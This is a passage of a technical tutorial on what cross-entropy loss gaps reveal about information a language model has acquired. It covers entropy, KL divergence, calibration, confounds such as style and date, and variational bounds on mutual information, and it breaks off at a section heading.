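# What loss differences can and cannot reveal about information a model has acquired

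## What cross-entropy loss measures

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are usually words or fragments of words, and a tokenizer splits the text into them. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. This training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens.

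Because the loss is measured in units of information, researchers also use it as evidence of what a model has learned. They compare a model's loss on some text with a baseline, which may be the loss of another model, the loss of the same model with less context, or the loss on a comparable text. The difference is called the loss gap. If the model's loss is lower, they conclude that it has acquired information the baseline lacks. Whether this conclusion follows depends on the choice of baseline and on what "having information" means. The concepts needed to judge such arguments come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Nearly all of them can be introduced with the example of a coin.

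### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability q that a predictor gave it in advance:

surprise(x) = −log₂ q(x)

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit of surprise is the bit. If a predictor gives heads a 50% probability, the surprise is 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. If it gives heads 90%, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. The logarithm makes surprises add when probabilities multiply. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the scale with playing cards. Learning a card's suit gives 2 bits of information, learning which card it is gives 5.7 bits, and learning the order of a shuffled deck gives 225.6 bits.

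Now suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 90% of the time. Call its true distribution P and the predictor's distribution Q. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the outcomes come from P and the predictions from Q:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

A predictor that takes this coin for a fair one averages 1 bit per flip. One that puts heads at 80% averages 0.522 bits. The best possible predictor puts heads at 90% and averages 0.469 bits, and this lowest attainable average is the entropy of the coin:

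H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy belongs to the coin, whoever is predicting it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin has none. What a predictor pays on top of the entropy, because its probabilities differ from the true ones, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

For the biased coin, the KL divergence is 0.053 bits for the 80% predictor and 0.531 bits for the fair-coin predictor. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. It is also asymmetric. Mistaking a fair coin for a 90% coin gives 0.737 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for the opposite mistake. A predictor that gives zero probability to something that can happen has an infinite KL divergence.

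Mutual information concerns two variables. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, and a witness reports the result, correctly nine times in ten. Before the report the uncertainty about the flip is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.469 bits, so the report removes 0.531 bits on average. In general,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, for someone who knows X. It is no accident that 0.531 has now turned up twice. Anyone who ignores the witness goes on saying 50% about a flip that, given the report, is 90% likely to have gone one way. The KL divergence of that stubborn prediction equals the information in the report, an equivalence that Zhang and colleagues include among the standard properties of mutual information. It is the reason why loss gaps bear on information at all. The definition does ignore how much computation it takes to exploit X,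 and there it parts company with usable information, a later topic.

### Loss as a code length

A model's loss on a text is the sum of the surprise of every token in the text, each given the tokens before it. Reported losses are usually this total divided by the number of tokens. The total is almost exactly the size of the file produced by compressing the text with the model's predictions.

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, converts the predictions into binary code. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a segment as wide as its predicted probability. It keeps the segment of the token that actually occurred, divides that segment according to the predictions for the second token, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of these probabilities, which is the probability the model gave to the whole text.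 The sender then transmits a binary number that identifies this interval. The number needs about −log₂ of the width in digits, so a narrower interval takes more digits. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, the 90% predictor ends with an interval of width 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which corresponds to 3.63 bits, the sum of the three surprises.

This procedure has an overhead of at most 2 bits for a complete text of any length, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026). By Shannon's source coding theorem, no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language-model training already optimizes for maximum compression. So if one model's total loss on a document is 100 bits lower than another's, the first model can be used to store that document in about 100 fewer bits.

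However, the receiver needs the same model to decode the file, so strictly the bits needed to store the model's parameters should count too, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out. A model that has memorised a novel compresses it to almost nothing, but only because the model's weights now store the novel's bits. This is not a problem for someone asking what a model has acquired, since those are the bits to detect, but it means that a low loss does not prove the text itself is simple.

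### Units and tokenizers

Training software generally uses the natural logarithm, which gives losses in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, so dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. The two units are easy to mix up. Zhang and colleagues say they use base-2 logarithms throughout their section on information theory, but the cross-entropy function they print there uses the natural logarithm. Its output of 0.9486 is therefore in nats, or 1.37 bits.

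Tokenizers cause more trouble. Suppose one model cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and averages 3.2 bits per token, while another cuts it into 200 tokens and averages 4 bits. (A byte is the storage unit that holds one plain English letter.) The second model looks worse per token, but both need 800 bits for the text. Dividing by the number of bytes, which no tokenizer can change, gives both the same score of 0.8:

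bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits per token)

Many evaluations report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, instead of the loss itself. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains how to convert perplexity to bits per byte by taking its base-2 logarithm and rescaling from tokens to bytes.

The standard calculation is still slightly inaccurate because it counts only the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, although the same text can usually be encoded as several different sequences. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit different kinds of text, reports that this error is typically under 0.5%. An error of that size doesn't matter for most purposes, but it may matter when the loss gap is itself a fraction of a per cent.

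Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, their bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and it differed by 0.88 between two published tokenizers that both had 200,000 tokens. These differences arise because the tokenizer's vocabulary is learned from data. Common strings become single tokens, so even a uniform guess over tokens favours common text. If the tokenizer instead splits text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes, an untrained model of this kind scores exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block size.

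Two tokenizer–model pairs that assign the same probability to every text get the same score in bits per byte. This is the right property for measuring information, provided the conclusion is about the pair and not the model alone. When both losses come from the same tokenizer on the same text, as with two checkpoints from a single training run, losses per token can be compared directly.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

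The coin examples suggest that loss is always the sum of two parts, and a line of algebra confirms it. Since log q = log p − log(p/q),

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

CE(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

For text, P is the true distribution of the next token given the preceding ones, and the loss averages both terms over contexts. The entropy term depends on the text and on how much context is available, so only the KL term depends on the model. When two models are evaluated on the same text with the same context, the entropy cancels, and their loss gap is the difference between their KL divergences. For the biased coin, the gap between the fair-coin predictor and the 80% predictor is 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits, which equals the difference between their KL divergences, 0.531 − 0.053.

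Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so nobody can separate a model's loss on it into entropy and KL divergence, even with a larger corpus. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with a classic sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers are certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the answer to a question about it has zero entropy. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of one bit, all of it KL divergence. A model also has a loss of one bit where a writer could equally well have chosen either of two synonyms, but there the whole bit is entropy. Because the losses are equal, telling the two cases apart takes human judgement about language.

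Because KL divergence is never negative, any model's expected loss is an upper bound on the entropy, and the lowest loss among many models gives the tightest bound. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method to get a bound of about 0.71 bits per byte for its text. The bound depends on how much context the models are given. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models on web text and found that the loss per character kept falling out to roughly 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau, whereas on poetry it seemed to level off. Their web results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of English approaches zero as the context grows.

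A more definite estimate requires extrapolation. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted curves to the losses of five families of models on web text from August 2026 to estimate the floor the curves were approaching. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), within a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats (0.38 to 0.48 bits). They set the top of that range at the lowest loss any model had achieved, and the estimate assumes that the curves keep their shape beyond the largest models measured. One of their models, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte, of which KL divergence makes up 25% to 42%, depending on where in the range the floor lies.

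A model's average uncertainty can match its loss even when the loss is above the entropy of the language, so it is not a reliable estimate of that entropy. For three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, the average entropy of the predictions closely matched the loss at long contexts. Nearly perfect models would produce this match, but they caution that this is not the only explanation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 5% probability occur 5% of the time, and its average uncertainty equals its loss. They show that for any calibrated predictor, the KL term is exactly the mutual information between context and next token that the prediction fails to capture.

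A large KL term does not always mean that a model needs more data. Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are sources of text that an efficient compressor can shrink exactly to their entropy, on average, while the total loss of every efficient next-token predictor exceeds that entropy by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers assume they exist.

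### Three meanings of "the model has the information"

When people say that a model has some information, they may mean that its predictions reflect the information, that the information affects its behaviour, or that the information could be extracted from its weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Cross-entropy loss directly measures the first, for the text the researcher scores and the context the researcher supplies.

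A model's output comes from its predicted probabilities, so information that changes what the model writes must also change its predictions somewhere, though perhaps not on the text that anyone scored. A change in predictions is less closely tied to a change in output. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 10% while a wrong answer stays at 60%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 3.3 bits, but a model that always outputs its most likely answer still gives the wrong one. Schaeffer and Koyejo looked at one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers and compared its bits per byte on four benchmarks with its scores on them. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics, whereas a tight link would have produced correlations near −1. The link is weak partly because loss depends on the exact wording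 of an answer, while a benchmark usually checks only whether the answer is right.

A fact can be recoverable from a model's activations even when the model assigns the correct answer a very low probability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then measured how reliably different scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Some scores used only the model's token probabilities, while another came from a linear classifier that read the model's activations. The classifier did better in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers had trained it on other questions, so it learned to recognize correct answers from the activations without seeing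 the tested facts. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer almost certainly has a probability below 1%, which means a loss of more than six bits. Anyone looking only at that loss would conclude that the model had not acquired the fact.

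## State the claim and choose the comparison

A loss measures how well a model predicts a particular text from a particular context. A claim about acquired information must therefore specify the text, the context and the baseline to be testable. The claim "the model knows about the pandemic" specifies none of these. A testable version would be that the model needs fewer bits than last year's model to encode news reports about the pandemic. However, the newer model could also need fewer bits because it is better at predicting news reports in general.

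### The four comparisons

A researcher can compare two models on the same text. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a series of models whose training data stop at successive years. On the word "COVID-19", with no preceding context, the pre-pandemic models have very high perplexity and the later ones very low perplexity. A gap like this can support the claim that one model's predictions reflect something about the text that the other's do not.

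The researcher can also keep the model fixed and change its context. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin et al., 2021) does this with translation models. The English word "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. If adding the earlier sentences lowers the loss on the correct translation, the researcher can claim that those sentences contain information about the translation and that the model uses it.

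Comparing a model's loss before and after further training can support the claim that the training supplied information. The two versions share an architecture, a tokenizer and all their earlier training, so a difference in their losses has fewer possible explanations.

Finally, to support a claim that a model has memorised some of its training text, a researcher can compare its loss on that text with its loss on text it never saw. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents language models of pre-1918 Polish, reports gaps of 0.025, 0.027 and 0.067 nats per token (0.036, 0.039 and 0.097 bits) for models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters. Training had reached its second pass over the data, and the paper attributes the larger gaps in larger models to their memorising more of the repeated text. This comparison uses losses on different texts, which causes a problem that the other three comparisons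 avoid.

### Two models on one text

Call the baseline's predictions B and the model's predictions M. As in the previous section, the entropy of the text cancels, which leaves

gap = KL(P‖B) − KL(P‖M)

Since KL(P‖M) cannot be negative, the baseline's KL divergence is at least as large as the gap. So, sampling error aside, a gap of 0.3 bits per token proves that the baseline's loss is at least 0.3 bits per token above the entropy. The gap doesn't measure how much information the model has acquired, because a worse baseline would widen it without any change to the model.

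On flips of a fair coin, a baseline that gives heads 90% and tails 10% has an average loss of 1.737 bits, and a model that gives each side 50% has a loss of 1 bit. The model's loss is 0.737 bits lower, yet it has no information about how any flip will land. The gap does support the claim that the model's predictions fit a fair coin and the baseline's do not. The wording of the claim matters because "the model has learned about the coin" could mean either that the model can predict individual flips better than chance or that its probabilities fit the coin.

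The same identity applies to a model before and after training. If the loss on a set of medical questions falls by 2 bits per answer, the earlier model's predictions were at least 2 bits per answer worse than the best possible ones. The model may have improved by learning medical facts, or by learning that answers consist of a single capital letter.

### One text with and without context

Now let Y be the text and X the piece of information that the researcher adds to the context. Without X, no predictor can get below H(Y). With X, the floor drops to H(Y|X). Real predictions add a KL divergence in each case:

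loss without X = H(Y) + KL(without)

loss with X = H(Y|X) + KL(with)

The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, so

gap = I(X; Y) + KL(without) − KL(with)

If both sets of predictions also use some other context, every term is conditional on that context. The gap is too high when the predictions without X fall further short of the best possible predictions than those with X do, and too low in the opposite case. If the two shortfalls are equal, they cancel, and the gap is correct by coincidence.

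The witness from the previous section gives numbers for this. Y is a fair coin, and X is a report that agrees with it 90% of the time, so I(X; Y) is 0.531 bits. A model that puts 90% on whatever the witness reports has a loss of 0.469 bits. A model that puts 99% on it has a loss of 0.677 bits, because the one report in ten that is wrong costs it 6.64 bits. Pairing each of these with the two baselines gives four estimates of the same 0.531 bits:

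| Baseline without the report | Model 90% sure of the report | Model 99% sure of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (loss 1 bit) | 0.531 | 0.323 |
| 90/10 (loss 1.737 bits) | 1.268 | 1.060 |

Neither estimate in the bottom row can be the amount of information about the coin, because the coin contains only 1 bit. Overconfidence can also hide almost all of the information. At 99.9% confidence, the model's loss is 0.998 bits, so the gap from the 50/50 baseline shrinks to 0.002 bits, although the witness is as reliable as before.

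McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that a difference of two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. (Variational bounds get a definite direction in other ways, such as using a baseline whose entropy is known.) They tried the estimate on real text and got 120.34 bits for pairs of related news articles and 54.72 bits for English sentences and their German translations. On shuffled pairs, where the true value should be about zero, they got −2.38 and −2.64 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so these figures must come from prediction or sampling errors. Errors of this size hardly matter for an estimate of 120 bits, but they would undermine a claim that rests on a gap of 2 bits.

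Similarly, when Fernandes and colleagues gave translation models without pretraining more of the preceding source sentences, the gap grew at first and then sometimes fell. A longer context includes the shorter one, so it cannot contain less information, and the models were making worse use of it.

Fernandes and colleagues used one complete model both with and without context, so differences in architecture, training or random seed could not contribute to the gap. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020), which introduced this kind of gap for translation under the name cross-mutual information, had instead taken its baseline from the translation model's own decoder, the component that produces the output. But a single model can still be worse calibrated in one condition than in the other. If it always had context during training, removing the context gives it unfamiliar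 input, which raises KL(without) and inflates the gap. To guard against this, Fernandes and colleagues randomly varied the number of context sentences during training.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. The model that is 99% sure of the witness is miscalibrated, since the witness is right only 90% of the time. Replacing each 99% with 90% would lower its loss without new information. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits any predictor's loss into calibration error and refinement error. The calibration error is how much the loss would fall under the best adjustment that depends only on the predictions themselves. The refinement error is the loss that remains. For the 99% model, the calibration error is 0.208 bits and the refinement error is 0.469 bits.

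The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A number below 1 makes the predictions less confident. The researcher picks the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, which is used for neither training nor the final measurement. In the coin example, multiplying by 0.478 turns 99% into 90%, and multiplying by 0 turns the 90/10 baseline into 50/50. The losses become 0.469 bits and 1 bit, so the gap is 0.531 bits, which is the correct value.

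Both sides of the comparison need to be recalibrated, each with its own temperature. Recalibrating only the model in the bottom right corner of the table would move the estimate from 1.060 to 1.268, further from the true value. The held-out data used to fit the temperatures should also resemble the test text, because the best temperature differs from one dataset to another (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026).

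Recalibration repairs the coin example completely because nothing else is wrong with it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive what is left in general. If S is the prediction and X now stands for everything the predictor sees,

loss = calibration error + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y|X)

The middle term is information about the outcome that was in the input but did not reach the prediction. Their example amounts to someone who ignores the witness and always says 50%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated but do not use the 0.531 bits in the witness's report. Rescaling cannot recover those bits, because the prediction is the same in every case. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, relies on the same fact when it counts any reduction in loss from recalibration entirely as calibration error.

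If both sides are perfectly recalibrated, the gap equals the information one set of predictions carries about Y minus the information the other carries. This difference is cleaner than the raw gap, but it can still overestimate or underestimate I(X; Y) if one side leaves more of the information in its input unused than the other. A single temperature also won't perfectly recalibrate a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. It corrects general overconfidence but not, for example, a bias toward American spelling.

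Calibration matters most when comparing a model before and after training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that models trained only to predict text are typically well calibrated on the next token. They reason that if a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. Later training often undoes this calibration. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with versions tuned to follow instructions, using Wikipedia passages, stories and code written by people. Instruction tuning raised the loss on this text. So did lowering the base models' temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8, which changes no weights and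 so cannot have removed any knowledge. A chat model's higher loss on an encyclopedia article is therefore poor evidence that it has forgotten facts, unless the model has first been recalibrated.

Calibrating one model in a comparison to the other can ensure that the estimate errs in a known direction. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, studied how much a model's predictions depend on distant text. They trained a second model that saw only the last few words, and adjusted the full model until mixing in the second model's predictions could not improve it. The second model's loss minus the average entropy of the full model's predictions is then an upper bound on the information those predictions take from text further back than the second model could see. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the bound was 0.618 nats (0.89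 bits) for text more than 5 words back and 0.214 nats (0.31 bits) for text more than 30 words back.

### General quality, style and format

Even with perfect calibration, a loss gap may reflect real information other than the information the claim is about. A better model has a lower loss on nearly everything, so its lower loss on a text about an event may not come from information about that event. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists differences in training-data size and preprocessing among the confounders in model comparisons, and recommends isolating one factor at a time. Comparing two checkpoints from one training run comes close to isolating one factor.

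When the models are unrelated, a control text helps. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 0.20 bits per byte on reports of a recent election, and by 0.15 on reports of an election that both models' training data cover. General quality plausibly accounts for 0.15, and only the other 0.05 needs a more specific explanation. This assumes the general advantage is the same on both sets of reports, so the sets should match in style, length and source.

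Style is a confound because most tokens in a text state no facts. A model trained on more encyclopedia articles will predict the phrasing of a new article better, regardless of what it knows about the subject. Since the loss is a sum over tokens, researchers can see which tokens account for a difference in loss. If the difference is spread over connecting phrases and punctuation, it reflects style. A claim that a model has learned a fact should rest on the tokens that state the fact. For example, *Time Machine GPT* measures the perplexity of a single word.

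Another control is to give the confounding information to both sides. In a test of whether a document helps a model answer questions, the document may reveal the language, the topic and the expected length of an answer as well as the facts. A fairer baseline than an empty context is one that reveals all of these except the facts. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that subtracting a separate baseline's score is no substitute for this. Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Few words are, so a classifier does worse with the representation than with the word alone, and the subtraction gives a negative result even though the representation adds information. To measure what it adds, they compare a classifier given both the word and the representation with one given only the word. When they applied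 this method to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, they found that part-of-speech information not supplied by the word itself persisted in the later layers, where part-of-speech information had seemed to fade.

Claims about training need particular care with format, because fine-tuning teaches a model the form of the answers along with their content. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a control called train-before-test, in which the researcher tunes every model on the task before comparing them, so that all of them have learned the format. The tuning examples must not contain the facts under test, and good examples may be hard to find. Those supplied with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, are mostly about reading comprehension. On reasoning tasks, the outcome can depend heavily on the choice of training set.

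### Topic and date

These two confounds are most serious when a researcher compares a model's loss on text it trained on with its loss on text it did not. The texts differ, so their entropies no longer cancel. The loss on the training text can also fall below that text's entropy, because training has fitted the model to the text, and the model may assign a high probability to a passage that nobody could have predicted.

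The gap between the model's loss on the text it trained on and its loss on the unseen text has two parts. The first is the difference in difficulty between the texts, which would also affect a copy of the model trained without the first text. The second is the extra reduction in loss that training on the text produced on that text compared with the unseen one. Whatever the model learned from the text about grammar or the world in general lowers both losses and cancels out. So even when the two texts are equally difficult, the gap measures only memorisation of the particular text and understates how much the model learned from it.

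The seen and unseen texts are usually not equally difficult. Researchers often take the unseen text from after the end of a model's training data, so its topics and vocabulary differ. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets built for membership inference, which means guessing whether a given item was in the training data. One dataset contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 on. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, identified 94.7% of the older pages while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. The best published method that did use a language model identified 43.2%. Choosing texts closer in date helps less than one might hope. Scientific preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain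 either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that March, or a marker from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

Difficulty can also change over time. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects 23,777 puzzles with their posting dates, including 254 posted after the training cutoff of most of the models it tests. The paper warns that a lower score on these 254 could mean either that the older puzzles were in the models' training data or that the newer ones are harder. It measures accuracy, but the same ambiguity affects loss.

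In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) varied the date of a text while keeping its topic nearly constant. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and found the month when each model's perplexity was lowest. Because perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable, they rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1 and compared only the shapes of the curves. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For the RedPajama model, it was lowest in 2019, even though the training data included a copy from March 2023, because web pages in the data contained many older versions. A developer's stated cutoff date is therefore an unreliable way to separate text a model has seen from text it hasn't. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current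 Year?* (2026) has since applied the method to five more models.

The best control is to split one collection of text at random before training and withhold one part. Date, topic and style then differ only by chance, and a word-counting classifier can check whether the split worked. *Leak It* (2026) checked a randomly split dataset this way. Guessing from dates scored 0.556 and counting words scored 0.646, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some difference in wording remained. If nobody set text aside before training, a reference model that trained on neither text can estimate the difference in difficulty. If the reference model's losses show an equally large gap, the gap is not evidence of memorisation.

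## Variational bounds on mutual information and the direction of their errors

The difference between the loss without X and the loss with X can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information between X and Y, whereas a variational bound errs, on average, in only one direction. With a lower bound, an estimate of 3 bits supports the claim that X contains at least 3 bits about Y, even if the model that produced the estimate is poor.

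### The Barber–Agakov bound

David Barber and Felix Agakov published the simplest bound of this kind in 2003. With Y as the text and X as the information added to the context, as before, the loss with X is H(Y|X) + KL(with). Subtracting it from H(Y) gives

H(Y) − loss with X = I(X; Y) − KL(with)

and since KL divergence is never negative,

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss with X

This lower bound on mutual information holds for any model. Lowering the loss raises the bound, so ordinary training tightens it. The bound equals the mutual information when the model's predictions match the true distribution of Y given X.

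For the coin and the witness, H(Y) is 1 bit, which is also the loss of the 50/50 baseline. The earlier estimates from that baseline, 0.531 and 0.323 bits, are therefore valid lower bounds. A model that is 99.99% sure of the witness gives −0.329 bits, which is also a valid lower bound but a useless one, because mutual information is never negative. A bound near or below zero is therefore no evidence that X lacks information.

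The inequality holds for the average over the whole distribution, so a small test sample can give a result above I(X; Y) by chance. It also assumes that the model did not train on the test examples. A model that has memorised a thousand flips has zero loss on them, so the formula would give an estimate of one full bit even if the witness were guessing.

The main obstacle to computing the bound is H(Y), which a researcher knows when Y comes from a process with known probabilities, such as coin flips, but not when Y is natural text. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that H(Y) cancels when researchers compare how much information two variables carry about Y. If a model's loss on the same answers is 1.2 bits with document A and 1.5 bits with document B, the bound for A is 0.3 bits higher whatever H(Y) is. But this ranks only the bounds,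 so document B may still contain more information in a form that the model uses badly.

### A second model in place of the entropy

The usual workaround is to measure a loss without X and treat it as H(Y). This adds KL(without) to the estimate, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Losing the guarantee also changes how to choose among several results. Barber–Agakov results are all lower bounds on the same quantity, so the highest is the best, sampling error aside. But when both losses are estimated, a result may be the highest only because its baseline is the worst.

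Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *L²M*. They used Llama 3.1 405B, an open large language model from Meta, to estimate how much information the first half of a passage contains about the second half, and how this grows with the length of the passage. The passages came from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919. Their direct estimate is the model's loss on the second half alone minus its loss on the second half given the first, which they acknowledge is not a bound.

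Chen and colleagues also explain which prediction error should dominate. On short passages, the estimate tends to be too high. The model is trained on texts that begin with a marker, but the second half of a passage often starts mid-sentence, so the model predicts the first few tokens of that half badly. Chen and colleagues partly corrected this by mixing in a count-based entropy estimate for the first two tokens. On long passages, the estimate tends to be too low, because using thousands of tokens of context well is harder than predicting the second half alone. Since the error changes sign as passages get longer, the estimated growth is probably slower than the true growth. A smaller Llama model and DeepSeek V3, another open model, gave lower estimates on long passages. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that these models capture long-range structure less well. That is plausible, but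 the inequality doesn't establish it, since better prediction of the second half alone would also lower the estimate.

The Barber–Agakov argument also works in reverse. If the researcher knows the true distribution of Y given X, and therefore H(Y|X), then

I(X; Y) ≤ loss without X − H(Y|X)

for any baseline, because the only remaining error is KL(without). Someone who knows that the witness is right 90% of the time can subtract 0.469 bits from the loss of any baseline and be sure that the result is at least 0.531.

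Chen and colleagues tried a second estimator, vCLUB, which doesn't need a separate prediction of Y without X. The second halves are shuffled among the passages so that Y is paired with the wrong X, and the model's loss with the right X is subtracted from its loss with the wrong one. If the model's predictions are exactly right, the result is an upper bound, and often a loose one. For a model that is 90% sure of the witness, the loss is 1.737 bits with shuffled reports and 0.469 with real ones, so vCLUB gives 1.268 bits. If the model is underconfident and only 60% sure, the estimate falls to 0.234 bits, which is below the true value.

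### True pairs against shuffled pairs

Another family of bounds removes H(Y) by comparing true pairs of X and Y with shuffled ones. Suppose X is a news article and Y is its headline. Shuffling the headlines among the articles produces pairs in which the two are unrelated. If a network can tell the true pairs from the shuffled ones, articles and headlines must share information. The network, called a critic, takes an article and a headline and outputs a score T(x, y).

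To turn scores into bits, Poole and colleagues start from Barber–Agakov and build the predictor out of the critic:

q(y|x) = p(y) e^T(x, y) / Z(x)

Here p(y) is the true frequency of each headline, and Z(x) is the average of e^T when article x is paired with headlines drawn at random, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss of this predictor is H(Y) − E_true[T] + E[ln Z(X)], where E_true is the average over true pairs. H(Y) now appears on both sides of the bound and cancels:

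I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E[ln Z(X)]

The remaining difficulty is computing Z(x), which requires averaging over all headlines for every article. The next three bounds handle this in different ways. Their formulas use natural logarithms, so the results are in nats.

**Donsker–Varadhan.** The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Replacing E[ln Z(X)] with the logarithm of a single average over shuffled pairs therefore keeps the inequality valid:

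I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), a 2018 method, trains a neural critic to maximize the right-hand side. The bound is tight when T is the logarithm of the density ratio, plus any constant. The density ratio is a pair's probability among true pairs divided by its probability among shuffled pairs. For the coin, this ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when report and flip agree and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when they differ. Its logarithm averages 0.531 bits over true pairs. The ratio itself averages 1 over shuffled pairs, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bound gives 0.531 bits.

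**NWJ.** This bound takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. It uses the fact that ln z is never greater than z/e:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

As before, training raises the right-hand side. Because the second average is not inside a logarithm, a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the bound for a fixed critic. But the critic also has to get the absolute size of its scores right, because the bound is tight only when T is exactly 1 plus the logarithm of the density ratio. On the coin, a critic that leaves out the 1 ranks every pair correctly but gets a bound of about 0.0003 bits instead of 0.531.

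**InfoNCE.** Here the network sees one article and K headlines, of which one is real and the others come from other articles. It learns to pick the real one, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a choice among K options. With f for the critic's score and y₁ for the real headline, the bound is

I(X; Y) ≥ E[ ln ( e^f(x, y₁) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(x, yⱼ)) ) ]

The right-hand side equals ln K minus the classification loss. This has the same form as the Barber–Agakov bound, except that the entropy of a random position among K, which is exactly ln K, replaces the unknown entropy of the headline. The best critic outputs the logarithm of the density ratio, plus any term that depends only on the article, since that term shifts all K scores equally and doesn't change the loss. Even with this critic, the bound becomes tight only as K grows. In the coin example with K = 2, the best critic gives a bound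 of 0.266 bits, half the true value, because half the time the two candidates are identical.

### A ceiling or a large variance

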